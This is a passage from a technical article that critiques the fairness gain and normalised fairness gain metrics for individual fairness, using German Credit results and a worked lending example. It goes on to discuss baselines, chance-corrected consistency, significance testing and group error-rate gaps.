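It also doesn't explain why the measure leaves out Bea and Cleo. They have similar finances and both repaid, but only Cleo got the loan. Theirs is the clearest case of unfair treatment among the six pairs, yet if a penalty fixed it by leading the model to approve Bea, the measure wouldn't count the improvement.

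### From FG to NFG

The *fairness gain* (FG) is a share of the pairs with different outcomes:

FG = (similar pairs with different true outcomes and the same prediction) / (similar pairs with different true outcomes)

Four of the six linked pairs have different outcomes, and three of those four get matching decisions, so FG is 0.75.

Djiberou Mahamadou and colleagues acknowledge a drawback. Predictions can agree without any penalty, for instance because a weak model wrongly approves a defaulter along with a similar person who repaid. They therefore compute FG again for the same model with the penalty weight α (the λ of other papers) set to zero, and subtract it:

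NFG = FG(α) − FG(0)

The second term is the fairness gain (FG) of the unregularised baseline model. According to the paper, the result lies between −1 and 1, and a model enforces individual fairness if the result is above zero.

The paper's names for these quantities are inconsistent. The text beside the second formula calls the difference the "Fairness Gain score", while the abstract calls it the normalised fairness gain. The reported results use FG for the share before subtraction and NFG for the difference, which is clearer. "Normalised" usually suggests rescaling, but here it refers only to subtracting the baseline. A reported "fairness gain" of 0.3 could be either quantity, so readers may need to check which one it is.

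Subtraction removes the mistakes that the twin already made, but not those that the penalty added. The retrained model from the earlier example refuses Adam, Bea and Cleo. All four pairs with different outcomes now get matching decisions, so FG rises to 1 and NFG is +0.25. The improvement comes entirely from refusing Cleo, who repaid.

Now suppose retraining had instead led the model to approve Bea, keep approving Cleo and keep refusing Adam. It would be right about all three, and Bea and Cleo would get the same decision. The share of linked pairs with matching decisions would stay at four out of six. But Adam and Bea would no longer get the same decision, so FG would fall to 0.5 and NFG would be −0.25. Under the paper's rule, only the model that refuses two creditworthy people counts as enforcing individual fairness.

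### A similarity condition that admits everyone

The formal definition includes a pair if K ≤ σ, where K is the similarity between the two people and σ is a threshold the evaluator chooses. In the paper's example, K = exp(−δd), the two people's similarity falls from 1 towards 0 as the distance d between them grows. In the experiment, σ was 1, the largest value K can take, so every pair met the condition.

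A lower threshold would have made matters worse, because the inequality is reversed and excludes the most similar pairs. With δ = 1 and σ = 0.5, it drops Dan and Eva, who are 0.1 apart and have a similarity of 0.90, but keeps Adam and Gita, who are 5 apart and have a similarity of 0.007. The condition would make sense if K were a distance, and Petersen and colleagues do apply their cut-off to a distance. An evaluator using FG should likewise set a maximum distance, or require K ≥ σ.

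Including every pair lowers FG for the seven borrowers from 0.75 to 0.5. The two defaulters and five people who repaid make ten pairs with different outcomes, and five of these pairs get matching decisions. One of the five is Adam and Gita, who have the weakest and the strongest finances in the group. The model refuses both, which now counts as a fairness gain.

### A function of two error rates

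Once every pair qualifies, similarity plays no part in the score, and FG follows from the model's error rates alone. Take all pairs made up of one actual positive and one actual negative. The model predicts both positive if it is right about the positive and wrong about the negative. The share of pairs for which this happens is the true positive rate times the false positive rate. It predicts both negative if it is wrong about the positive and right about the negative. Adding the two shares gives

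FG = TPR · FPR + FNR · TNR

where TPR = 1 − FNR and TNR = 1 − FPR. Substituting these leaves an expression in the two error rates:

FG = FPR + FNR − 2 · FPR · FNR

The lender's baseline model from the first example can serve as a check. It approves 74 of the 100 people who repaid and 24 of the 100 who defaulted. Of the 10,000 possible pairs of one person who repaid and one who defaulted, it approves both people in 74 × 24 = 1,776 and refuses both in 26 × 76 = 1,976. The total is 3,752 pairs, or 0.3752 of all pairs. The error rates of 0.24 and 0.26 give the same number.

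Every pair that counts towards FG contains exactly one error, since the outcomes differ and the predictions don't. This is true however the evaluator selects the pairs, although the formula in terms of error rates needs all of them. Some unwelcome results follow:

| Model | FPR | FNR | FG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lender's baseline | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.375 |
| Coin toss for each applicant | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
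| Approves everyone | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Refuses everyone | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always wrong | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A lender that replaced its model with a coin toss would have an NFG of about +0.12. If it instead cut both error rates to 0.20, FG would fall to 0.32 and NFG would be about −0.06. When both error rates are below one half, raising either one raises FG. If one rate is already above one half, raising the other lowers FG because the predictions become less uniform.

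The five consistency measures described earlier share the weakness of giving a constant model their best possible result, but they don't inherently penalise accuracy. A perfectly accurate model can do well on nearest-neighbour consistency if people with different outcomes have clearly different features, whereas its FG is zero on any data.

FG also does not measure differences between groups. The lender's baseline has an FNR gap of 15 percentage points. Suppose a mitigated model refused 16 of the 60 people in group A who repaid and 10 of the 40 in group B, with no change among the defaulters. The gap would shrink to under 2 points, but the overall FNR would still be 26%, so NFG would be zero.

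### The German Credit experiment

Djiberou Mahamadou and colleagues divided the 1,000 people in German Credit into five equal folds with the same mix of outcomes. They trained each model on four folds, tested it on the fifth, and averaged the results. According to R Documentation's *german {gamclass}*, the dataset contains 700 good and 300 bad credits, so each test fold of 200 people had 140 good and 60 bad credits.

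The experiment compared plain logistic regression with two versions that add a graph Laplacian regulariser. The first, an earlier method that the paper calls IFDA (Individual Fairness through Domain Adaptation), computes this penalty over the training data and the new applicants together, so it needs the applicants' features during training. The second, the paper's own method, IFRT (Individual Fairness through Reweighting and Tuning), computes the penalty on the training data alone. When new applicants arrive, it adjusts the trained model to reduce the penalty among them. The penalty weight was 10, and every model trained for 200 passes.

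A weakness of IFRT's adjustment step is that its objective contains only the penalty, with no term for prediction errors. A model that gives everyone the same score has a penalty of zero, so the step could in principle erase everything the model learned about who repays. How much it erases depends on when the engineers stop it. A model that gives everyone the same score would also have the highest possible FG.

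| | Logistic regression | IFDA | IFRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.778 | 0.772 | 0.773 |
| FNR | 0.518 | 0.763 | 0.743 |
| FPR | 0.13 | 0.047 | 0.053 |
| Attribute-swap consistency, sex | 0.940 | 0.958 | 0.963 |
| FG | – | 0.312 | 0.303 |
| NFG | – | 0.027 | 0.019 |

Subtracting NFG from FG gives the FG scores of the two unpenalised twins, 0.285 for IFDA and 0.284 for IFRT. More than nine tenths of each penalised model's FG was therefore present without the penalty. The NFG values depend on the choice of baseline, and would be several times larger if the score of the plain logistic regression were subtracted instead.

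AUC hardly changed, but the error rates changed a great deal. The penalty pulls scores towards one another, which can move many people across the cut-off without changing the ranking that AUC measures. AUC alone might therefore understate the penalty's effect.

It is less clear which way they crossed. The paper defines a label of 1 as credit granted, which would mean that the penalised models refused about three quarters of the creditworthy applicants. But the published rates don't fit that definition well. Under it, plain logistic regression would have classified only 60% of people correctly, when approving everyone would have been right for 70%. If the positives are instead the 300 bad credits, its accuracy is 75%, which is much more plausible for a model with an AUC of 0.778. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* documents that the original file codes good credits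 as 1 and bad ones as 2, so subtracting 1 from each label would have produced this reversal.

The penalised models were therefore probably lenient rather than strict. On the second reading, plain logistic regression approved 76% of applicants, IFDA 90% and IFRT 89%. The high FNR then means that the penalised models approved about three quarters of the bad credits, while the plain model approved about half. Pulling everyone's score towards the average can produce this result. If 30% of people are bad risks, the average predicted risk is about 0.3, so fewer people remain above a cut-off of 0.5.

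The dataset's cost matrix makes accepting a bad credit risk five times as costly as refusing a good one. With these costs, on the second reading, the mistakes of plain logistic regression cost 868 units per 1,000 applicants. Those of IFDA cost 1,177 and those of IFRT 1,152, about a third more. Neither AUC nor NFG reflects this increase. FG is the same on both readings because swapping the positive and negative classes only swaps FPR and FNR in the formula.

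### Recomputing the published scores

Because σ included every pair, the FG of each penalised model should be calculable from its error rates. The formula gives 0.237 × 0.047 + 0.763 × 0.953 = 0.738 for IFDA and 0.717 for IFRT. The published values are less than half as large, at 0.312 and 0.303.

The difference comes from the denominator. A test fold of 200 people contains 19,900 pairs, of which 140 × 60 = 8,400 have different outcomes. Multiplying 0.738 and 0.717 by 8,400/19,900 gives 0.312 and 0.303, which match the published values to three decimal places. The published figures are therefore shares of all pairs, although the paper's formula divides by only the pairs with different outcomes. Error rates averaged over five folds needn't reproduce an average of five scores exactly, but such a close match for both models is unlikely to be a coincidence. The match also confirms that the similarity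 condition excluded nobody.

With this denominator, FG can't reach 1 on German Credit. A model that approves everyone would score 0.422, because only 42% of pairs have different outcomes. This ceiling depends on how common defaults are, and R Documentation notes that the German Credit data heavily oversample bad credits. In a loan book where 5% of borrowers default, a sample of 200 people would have a ceiling below 0.10. The same error rates would then produce a much smaller FG, so scores calculated this way are not comparable between datasets.

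The gains need the same correction. Dividing by only the pairs with different outcomes raises an NFG of 0.027 to 0.064 and one of 0.019 to 0.045. In a fold of 200 people, IFDA gave matching predictions to roughly 540 more pairs than its twin did, and IFRT to roughly 380 more. Each of these additional pairs contains one correct prediction and one error.

A positive NFG in this experiment therefore means that the penalty changed the overall error rates so that predictions became more uniform across the whole test set. It is not evidence about similar applicants, because the calculation does not include similarity. It is also not evidence about gaps between men and women or young and old people, because the study reports only overall error rates, and many combinations of group error rates would produce the same overall rates.

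### High consistency, small gain

Djiberou Mahamadou and colleagues based their main conclusion on comparing NFG with attribute-swap consistency, for which they swapped sex, age and both together. The penalised models had swap scores of about 0.96 but gains of 0.03 or less, so a model can look individually fair when the penalty has added little. The researchers compared the models using an analysis of variance, which tests whether any of several averages differ, and Tukey's test, which finds the pairs that do. For some sensitive attributes, plain logistic regression was statistically indistinguishable from the penalised models.

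The conclusion is right, but it doesn't depend on their new score. A swap score of 0.96 looks larger than an NFG of 0.027 because the swap score is a level and NFG is a difference. Subtracting the baseline from the swap scores makes the two comparable. IFDA gained 0.018 over plain logistic regression and IFRT gained 0.023. These gains are about as small as the two NFG values, although IFRT leads here and IFDA leads on NFG. The subtraction exposes the small gain, and an evaluator can apply it to any of the usual consistency measures without taking on the problems of FG.

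Whether the swap gains are small is also debatable. Changing the recorded sex altered the decision for about 60 people in 1,000 under plain logistic regression, 42 under IFDA and 37 under IFRT, so the penalised models removed 30% and 38% of the changes seen under the plain model. With a baseline of 0.94, no intervention can add more than 0.06, so the difference alone makes a substantial reduction look trivial. Reporting the baseline and model scores lets a reader calculate both the difference and the percentage reduction.

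A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't establish equality here. Each average rests on five folds, so the tests have limited power to detect a difference of two percentage points. Any two of the five training sets also share three quarters of their people, so the results don't strictly meet the tests' assumption of independence.

The sex attribute is also doubtful, because German Credit records sex and marital status in one combined field. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository page for the corrected data, sex cannot be recovered from that field. The swap test can still detect whether the model responds to the column labelled as sex, but it can't establish how the model would treat the same applicant as a man and as a woman.

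### Later use

No later paper appears to have adopted FG or NFG. Zhao and Ng cite the study for its use of similarity graphs and of a fairness condition limited to nearby people, but they use neither score. They compare models with and without a penalty, which serves the purpose that motivated NFG, but they measure the mean absolute difference over linked pairs, which doesn't require true outcomes.

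Their measure also works for models that predict an amount. FG doesn't apply to these models because it depends only on whether two predictions are the same or different. Zhao and Ng trained one such model to predict employees' salaries. With a light penalty, the mean difference between linked people's predictions fell from 0.083 to 0.074 on their logarithmic salary scale, and the model's root mean square error fell from 5,252 to 5,097. By contrast, if a penalty lowered both error rates of a classifier and both were already below one half, its NFG over all pairs would be negative, no matter how much more alike it made the predictions for similar people.

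## Choosing the baseline and checking what caused the gain

A gain in individual fairness is the difference between two models' fairness scores, so it depends on the baseline as much as on the mitigated model. The lender's evaluator can choose among several baselines, each suited to a different question.

| Baseline | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Unregularised twin | What did the penalty add? |
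| Well-tuned ordinary model | Is the mitigated model better than normal practice? |
| Model now in use | What will change for applicants? |
| Trivial predictors, such as approving everyone | Could a useless model get this score? |

The unregularised twin must differ from the mitigated model only in the penalty, so both need the same data, starting weights, length of training and cut-off. Setting the penalty weight to zero may not be enough to remove the penalty. IFRT, the method proposed by Djiberou Mahamadou and colleagues, trains a model and then adjusts it by minimising the penalty alone. The penalty weight α appears only in the training step, so the evaluator must both set α = 0 and skip the adjustment to produce a twin free of the penalty.

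A baseline twin can also be weak if engineers chose its settings to suit the mitigated model. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, compared twelve mitigation methods with ordinary training on seven image datasets. Many did not reliably beat a well-tuned ordinary model. The researchers measured only group fairness, since similarity between images is hard to define, but poor tuning can also distort a consistency score. The optimiser and its learning rate clearly affected both accuracy and disparities, while model depth, batch size and weight decay mattered less. An evaluator with limited time should therefore tune the optimiser and learning rate first.

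*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) leaves every model at its default settings in eight evaluations. This separates the effect of the intervention from that of tuning, but it can't show that the intervention beats a tuned model.

Tuning produces many candidate models, so the evaluator needs a rule for picking one. Suppose one ordinary model classifies 82% of group A and 70% of group B correctly, while another classifies 80% and 74% correctly. The best accuracy is 82% for group A and 74% for group B, and Tan and colleagues pick the model closest to that pair, which here is the second. For individual fairness, a similar rule would pick the most consistent model among those with nearly the best accuracy.

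The mitigated model and the baseline should also get the same number of tuning attempts and similar computing time. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) found that some fairness methods had higher test accuracy than ordinary models of the same type. They suggest that extra computation may be one reason, since one of these methods took about ten times as long to train.

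The model now in use may be years old and rely on fewer features. Comparing the mitigated model with it measures the combined effect of the penalty and every other change. That comparison is suitable for telling applicants what to expect, but it can't show how much of the gain came from the penalty. Trivial predictors take very little effort to test, though approving everyone will usually beat the mitigated model if consistency is the only measure.

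### The same model with two different gains

The German Credit results show how much the choice of baseline matters. The published FG of IFDA was 0.312, and its NFG implies that its twin scored about 0.285. Djiberou Mahamadou and colleagues reported no FG for plain logistic regression, but its error rates of 0.13 and 0.518 are enough to calculate one. At those rates, the model would give matching predictions in 51.3% of the pairs with different outcomes, which make up 42.2% of all pairs, so its FG is about 0.217.

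| Baseline | IFDA's gain | IFRT's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Unregularised twin | 0.027 | 0.019 |
| Plain logistic regression | 0.095 | 0.086 |

IFDA's gain is three and a half times as large when the baseline is plain logistic regression. FG is a poor measure of individual fairness, but the choice of baseline can change the size of the gain on any score.

The gap between the baselines is odd, because the twin is also a logistic regression without a fairness penalty. Trained to convergence on the same data, the two should make the same predictions. The twin may have been under-trained, though the published results can't confirm this. It started with all weights at zero, which gives everyone a score of 0.5, and took at most 200 steps at a learning rate of 0.1. Standard software fitted the plain model with a different optimiser. If the twin stopped early, its scores would still have been close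 together, and fewer people would have crossed the cut-off into the rarer class. But Djiberou Mahamadou and colleagues write that they computed NFG at convergence, so under-training can explain the gap only if their stopping rule ended training too soon.

Whatever the cause, the twin's FG limits its possible error rates. If its FPR was between IFDA's 0.047 and plain logistic regression's 0.13, its FNR was between about 0.69 and 0.74. The FNR rose from 0.518 in the plain model to 0.763 in IFDA, so about 70% or more of that rise probably occurred without the penalty. An evaluator who used only the plain model as a baseline would have attributed the whole rise to the penalty. Comparing the twin's training loss with that of the standard software would show whether training had finished.

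### Selection rates and agreement by chance

Under the more plausible reading of the German Credit labels, plain logistic regression flagged about 24% of applicants as bad risks and IFDA flagged about 10%, while AUC barely changed. This suggests that smoothing pushed many scores below the fixed cut-off. The smoothing could have come from the penalty, short training or both.

A change like this raises agreement between everybody, similar or not. If a model flags a share p of people, two people chosen at random get the same decision with probability

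C = p² + (1 − p)²

When p is 24%, C is about 0.64. When p is 10.4%, IFDA's rate before rounding, C is about 0.81. A consistency score could therefore rise substantially even if the model had learned nothing about which people are similar.

The simplest control is to reset the threshold. The evaluator ranks a validation set by the mitigated model's scores, finds the cut-off that flags the same share of people as the baseline does, and applies it to the test set. For IFDA, that means flagging the riskiest 24% of applicants instead of everyone above 0.5. Any remaining gain in consistency can't come from a lower selection rate. A strong penalty may give many people identical scores, so that no cut-off flags exactly the right share. Breaking ties at random would treat people with identical scores differently, so the evaluator should accept a small mismatch and report it. If the lender intends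 to keep the cut-off at 0.5, the evaluator should report results at both cut-offs.

The other control keeps the original decisions and corrects the score for chance:

corrected consistency = (A − C) / (1 − C)

Here A is the observed agreement between similar people. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 if similar people agree no more often than random pairs. Suppose similar people agreed 80% of the time under the baseline and 90% under the mitigated model, and C was 0.64 and 0.81 as above. The corrected scores would be 0.44 and 0.47, so almost all of the ten-point gain would be due to chance agreement. The formula becomes unstable when nearly everyone gets the same decision, because 1 − C is close to zero.

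The same issue affects the published attribute-swap scores. Changing the recorded sex altered 30% fewer decisions under IFDA than under plain logistic regression, and 38% fewer under IFRT. But the number of people flagged also fell by more than half, from about 236 per 1,000 under the plain model to 104 under IFDA and 114 under IFRT. If swapping sex leaves the selection rate unchanged, the chance-corrected scores are 0.83 for the plain model, 0.77 for IFDA and 0.82 for IFRT. By this measure, the apparent improvement disappears, and IFDA looks worse than the plain model.

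Consistency measured on scores needs a different correction. A model that moves every score halfway towards the average halves the difference between any two people's scores but keeps their order the same. The evaluator can correct for this by dividing the mean difference between linked people by the mean difference between all people. For the lender's seven applicants, these are 0.11 and 0.26, a ratio of 0.42. Halving every difference leaves the ratio at 0.42, whereas a penalty that specifically brought similar people's scores closer together would lower it.

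### Penalty strength and matched accuracy

A strong enough penalty can make any model look consistent, so the evaluator should train models at several penalty strengths, such as 0, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100, and plot consistency against accuracy. Djiberou Mahamadou and colleagues tried several values and reported results for 10, which they chose to balance fairness against classification performance. Engineers should choose the value on a separate validation set, because if they use the same people to choose it and to report results, the reported gain may be partly due to chance.

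Other training settings can matter as much as the penalty strength. Ganesh, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Different Horses for Different Courses*, tested seven group-fairness methods while varying the batch size, learning rate, model architecture, random seed and penalty strength. On the Adult dataset, the method that an earlier benchmark had ranked best still led under that benchmark's settings, but other methods matched or beat it under different ones. With large batches and a high learning rate, most of the strong methods failed to converge, and two previously unremarkable ones got good fairness scores. A comparison under one set of training settings can therefore favour the method that suits those settings.

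If a strong fairness penalty raises consistency but lowers AUC, part of the gain might come simply from the model distinguishing less between people. Engineers can test this with a matched baseline, an ordinary model with the same lower AUC, which they might create by removing features or shrinking its weights with a standard penalty. If this baseline is about as consistent as the mitigated model, the similarity graph contributed little.

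A more direct control is to train with the same penalty after randomly reassigning the links between people. This placebo penalty still pulls scores together, but its links contain no information about who is similar. The difference in results between the real and placebo penalties, at the same accuracy, measures what that information added.

Cruz and Hardt developed a matching procedure for group fairness, called unprocessing. They take a model trained to have similar error rates across groups, drop that requirement, and choose a separate cut-off for each group to maximise accuracy. This recovers an unconstrained version of the model, which they can compare with ordinary models. They can also adjust the cut-offs of the trained model and an ordinary one until both have the same gap in error rates. In tests of 11,000 models, adjusting the cut-offs of the most accurate model matched or beat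 the other methods at every level of disparity.

The evaluator can run a similar test for individual fairness by taking the best ordinary model and smoothing its scores after training, using a method such as Petersen and colleagues' post-processing, until they are as consistent as the mitigated model's. If the smoothed model is at least as accurate as the mitigated one, the training penalty was unnecessary.

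### Who gets a different decision

Two mitigated models can have the same consistency and opposite effects on people. Among the lender's seven applicants, the baseline refuses Adam and Bea and approves Cleo, who has similar finances. Refusing Cleo raises nearest-neighbour consistency on decisions from 0.57 to 0.86, and so does approving Adam and Bea. To distinguish these outcomes, an evaluator has to compare each model with the baseline person by person, counting the people who move from refusal to approval and those who move the other way. Splitting the counts by group and true outcome shows which groups gained and whether the new decisions are correct.

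Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023), in *When mitigating bias is unfair*, made comparisons like this for group-fairness methods on five datasets. They used their procedure, FRAME, to check how many people the intervention affected, in which direction, who they were, how overall decision rates changed, and whether unfairness remained in any subgroup. They tuned the methods to have similar accuracy and fairness, yet the methods changed decisions for largely different people. Fewer than 9% of the people whose decision changed under at least one method had it changed under all of them. On Adult, most of the methods that equalise selection rates worked mainly by moving men into the unfavourable class. One gave about 17% of people the favourable prediction and another about 9%.

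Retraining the same method can also change who is affected. Krco and colleagues ran each method ten times and recorded the share of people whose prediction differed from the original model's.

| Dataset and method | Changed in an average run | Changed in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, separate cut-offs for each group | 8.57% | 8.49% |
| Adult, adversarial training | 11.55% | 4.15% |
| Adult, exponentiated gradient reduction | 18.89% | 0.06% |
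| COMPAS, exponentiated gradient reduction | 31.12% | 29.70% |

Exponentiated gradient reduction repeatedly retrains a model with different weights on the training examples. On Adult, there was almost nobody whose prediction it changed in every run, while on COMPAS it kept changing the same people's predictions. Stability should therefore be measured on each dataset rather than assumed from a method's reputation.

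None of these methods is a graph Laplacian regulariser, which may be more stable. IFDA starts from zero weights and follows a fixed sequence of steps, so a new random seed changes the result only if it also changes the training data. A penalty on differences between probabilities isn't convex in the model's weights, since it varies but can't exceed a fixed ceiling. The starting weights may therefore affect the final predictions, although Djiberou Mahamadou and colleagues describe their training objective as convex, which would rule that out. An evaluator should vary both the training sample and the starting weights.

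Predictions also differ between ordinary models. Ganesh and colleagues measured the share of people whose prediction differs between models of similar accuracy. Among ordinary models, the share was 55% on German Credit and 17% on Adult. Among models from the seven mitigation methods, it was 55% to 87% on German Credit and 28% to 47% on Adult.

The evaluator can measure how many decisions change from retraining alone by training the baseline twice on different samples and comparing the results. If 8% of decisions differ between the two baselines and 10% differ between a baseline and the model trained with the penalty, retraining could account for most of the changes.

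### Deliberately degraded baselines

A model can reduce unfairness just by becoming less informative. *Fairea* (Hort, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) presents a reference curve showing how much fairness a lender could get that way. As *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes it, the procedure replaces a random 10% of the original model's predictions with the most common class in the data. It repeats this for 20%, 30% and so on up to 100%, where everyone gets the same prediction. At each step it records accuracy and the difference between groups, averaged over many repetitions.

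A mitigation method that reduces unfairness but lowers accuracy has a good trade-off only if it beats this curve. Methods that improve both fairness and accuracy, worsen both, or raise accuracy while increasing unfairness are classified separately. Hort and colleagues tested twelve methods and found that 15% of cases had a worse trade-off than the degraded models, while in another 34% both accuracy and fairness fell. In a larger study of 17 methods, Chen and colleagues found that the methods significantly improved group fairness in 46% of scenarios and reduced both fairness and performance in 25%.

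Results in the project's code repository, maxhort's *Fairea*, cover replacement with the most common class, with the other class and with random labels.

The procedure needs to change before it can test consistency, because overwriting decisions at random can give different decisions to neighbours who previously agreed. Suppose a model flags 24% of people and neighbours agree 80% of the time. Replacing a random 10% of decisions with "not flagged" lowers agreement slightly, to about 79%. Replacing 50% raises it to only 83%, and it reaches 100% when everyone has the same decision. Almost any smoothing penalty would beat this baseline.

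A harder test is to degrade the baseline by raising its cut-off, so that it flags fewer people at each step until it flags nobody. The evaluator records accuracy and consistency at each step. Raising the cut-off uses no information about similarity. If a mitigated model doesn't beat the resulting curve, the lender could do at least as well by changing only the baseline's cut-off.

### Ranking imperfect models

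In practice neither model will satisfy individual fairness completely, so the evaluator must decide which comes closer. *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?* (Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues, 2025) sets out requirements for definitions that would make this possible. It argues that a fairness definition should rest on comparisons, and that finite evidence, such as a particular pair of people, should be enough to show any failure of individual fairness. It also argues that unfairness should have a direction, for example through an ordering of the possible decisions.

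Bea and Cleo are similar applicants, but Cleo received a loan and Bea was refused one. This violates consistency equally for both, though only Bea has a complaint, because she was treated worse. This comparison with similar applicants is limited as evidence. In Fleisher's example of a model that rejects everyone, no refused applicant could point to a similar person who was treated better.

One cautious way to rank two models is to compare the pairs for which each violates the Lipschitz condition. With L = 1, the lender's original model violates it only for Dan and Eva. The retrained model from the earlier example, which scores Adam, Bea and Cleo at 0.20, 0.30 and 0.45, violates it for that pair and for Bea and Cleo. The retrained model is therefore less fair by this ranking, even though the largest Lipschitz ratio is 1.5 for both models.

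Often each model violates the condition for some pair that the other treats acceptably, and this method then can't rank them. The evaluator has to decide whether to count violations, add up their sizes or give more weight to people the model harms. Ben-David and colleagues also adapt scores for individual unfairness to measure how harm is distributed between groups, while keeping the evidence about each person. The lender would therefore record how many people in each group have Bea's complaint.

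### Testing whether the gain is more than noise

The evaluator should compare the two models on the same test people, fold by fold, and analyse the differences. Some folds contain more borderline applicants than others, which affects both models, and taking the difference within each fold removes much of that variation. Djiberou Mahamadou and colleagues used unpaired tests to compare the models' average swap scores. For sex, the 95% interval for the gain over plain logistic regression ran from −0.004 to 0.040 for IFDA and from 0.001 to 0.045 for IFRT. A paired analysis might have given narrower intervals.

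NFG is already a paired difference, since each fold gives the model's score minus its twin's. The published test for NFG compared IFDA with IFRT rather than comparing either gain with zero. The reported means and standard deviations allow a rough check. With a standard deviation of about 0.01 over five folds, the gain is 6.0 standard errors above zero for IFDA and 4.2 for IFRT, and the usual threshold for five folds is 2.8. These figures are too optimistic because the training sets overlap. A common correction multiplies the variance by 1/5 + 1/4 instead of 1/5, where 1/4 is the ratio of test people to training people, which lowers the figures to about 4.0 for IFDA and 2.8 for IFRT. IFDA's small gain is probably not noise, but IFRT's is borderline, especially since the standard deviations are rounded.

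A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing a new sample from the test data and recalculating the gain. It must draw people rather than pairs, because pairs that share a person aren't independent. A fold of 200 people contains 19,900 pairs, and each person belongs to 199 of them. If a model flags 24% of people, the share of pairs that get the same decision has a standard error of about 0.003 when the pairs are treated as independent. Accounting for the overlap between pairs gives about 0.03, nine times as large.

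Drawing people with replacement inflates nearest-neighbour consistency scores, because someone who appears twice in the sample becomes their own nearest neighbour. The evaluator can avoid this by taking neighbours from a fixed reference population, such as the training data, so that a person's neighbours don't depend on who else is in the test sample. The bootstrap then only has to resample each person's difference in consistency between the two models. Zhao and Ng suggest the same approach, for the same reason, for scoring a single new applicant after deployment.

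This bootstrap keeps both trained models fixed, so it tests whether one particular model improved on another. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) points out that inference about a single fitted model ignores variation from the training sample and the fitting process. To show that a penalty generally helps, the evaluator has to retrain both models many times with different samples and seeds.

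Fixing the classifiers' seeds does not always make results repeatable. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, results varied between identical runs even though every classifier had a fixed seed, because a fairness tool randomised some decisions using a separate seed that nobody had set.

Chen and colleagues repeated each experiment 50 times with different random splits of the data. They used the Mann–Whitney test, which compares two sets of results without assuming a normal distribution, and Cohen's d, which divides the average difference by the variation between runs. The repetitions reuse the same people, so more repetitions can make a tiny difference statistically significant without adding data. Cohen's d has a similar problem, because a gain of 0.001 counts as large (d = 1) if results vary by only 0.001 between runs. The evaluator should therefore report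 the gain in its original units, for example as the number of applicants per 1,000 whose treatment became consistent.

In *Statistical inference for individual fairness*, Maity, Xue and colleagues (2021) developed a formal test that doesn't need pairs from the data. It changes each person's features in small steps that increase the model's prediction loss, while a penalty keeps the altered person similar to the original. It then divides the loss after these changes by the loss before. A model that treats similar people alike should have an average ratio close to 1. Maity and colleagues set the tolerance at 1.25, derived from the four-fifths rule in US employment guidelines. They reject a model as unfair if the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for the average ratio exceeds that tolerance.

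In ten runs of the test on Adult, the lower end averaged 3.68 for an ordinary neural network, and the test rejected the model every time. Removing the directions in the data that predict race and gender reduced the average to 1.66, but the test still rejected nine of the ten models. For SenSR, a method that trains for individual fairness, the average was 1.02 and the test never rejected the model. SenSR's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two classes, was 0.765, compared with 0.817 for the ordinary network.

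The test needs access to the model's gradients, so it suits a lender's own staff better than an outside auditor. A model can also pass because the search stopped before it found the unfair treatment, so Maity and colleagues recommend running the search for as many steps as the computing budget allows. To test a gain instead of a single model, the evaluator can calculate the ratio for each person under both models and put a confidence interval around the average difference. A model that gives everyone a score of 0.5 still passes, with a ratio of exactly 1.

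## Measuring the change in group error rates

A penalty that makes predictions more consistent may narrow the gaps in error rates between groups, widen them or leave them unchanged. To find out, the evaluator counts the errors that the same two models make in each group, using the same test people. This requires only each person's group, their true outcome and each model's decision about them, not a measure of similarity.

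The evaluator works out the FNR and FPR of each group under each model, then calculates

gap = FNR in group B − FNR in group A

change = |gap under the mitigated model| − |gap under the baseline|

and does the same for the FPR. A negative change means that the gap narrowed.

The evaluator should report the signed gaps as well as the change. If the mitigated model moved the lender's FNR gap from +15 points to −15, the absolute gap would be the same, but creditworthy people in group A would now be the ones refused more often. Subtracting the signed gaps would give −30 points, which looks like a large improvement.

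Both measurements also have to use the same cut-off. A lender can't claim both a consistency gain at a cut-off of 0.5 and a narrower gap at 0.6, because it can only use one cut-off.

### One name for several formulas

Many papers combine the two gaps into one number called the equalised odds difference, or something similar, but the formulas differ. AIF360 averages the signed differences in FPR and true positive rate. Fairlearn, another open-source toolkit, reports the larger of the two absolute differences by default and offers their mean as an option. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi, 2025) uses the name "equal odds" for an average.

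These formulas can lead to different conclusions about whether a model improved. Suppose the lender's mitigated model makes the same decisions as the baseline except that it approves 27 of the 60 defaulters in group B instead of 12. Group B's FPR rises from 20% to 45%, while group A's stays at 30%.

| Measure, in percentage points | Baseline | Mitigated | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| FNR gap (B − A) | +15 | +15 | no change |
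| FPR gap (B − A) | −10 | +15 | wider, and reversed |
| Average of signed FPR and true positive rate gaps | −12.5 | 0 | gap eliminated |
| Larger absolute gap | 15 | 15 | no change |
| Average of absolute gaps | 12.5 | 15 | wider |

The signed average is zero because the positive and negative differences cancel. It still shows whether a model is more generous to one group overall. In *ENH added agg argument to equalized odds difference and ratio*, the Fairlearn developers' review of the averaging option, one participant advised computing FPR and FNR separately to make any trade-off between them explicit.

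With more than two groups, Fairlearn takes the difference between the highest and lowest rates, so a tiny group can determine the result. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, one COMPAS model had an equalised odds difference of 1.000, the worst possible value. The test set of 1,235 defendants included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. Without those eight people, the value was 0.296.

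### Two ways to close a gap

A gap can close because the worse-off group gains or because the better-off group loses. Here are two mitigated models that the lender might train:

| | Baseline | Stricter with group A | More lenient with group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| FNR, group A | 12/60 = 20% | 21/60 = 35% | 12/60 = 20% |
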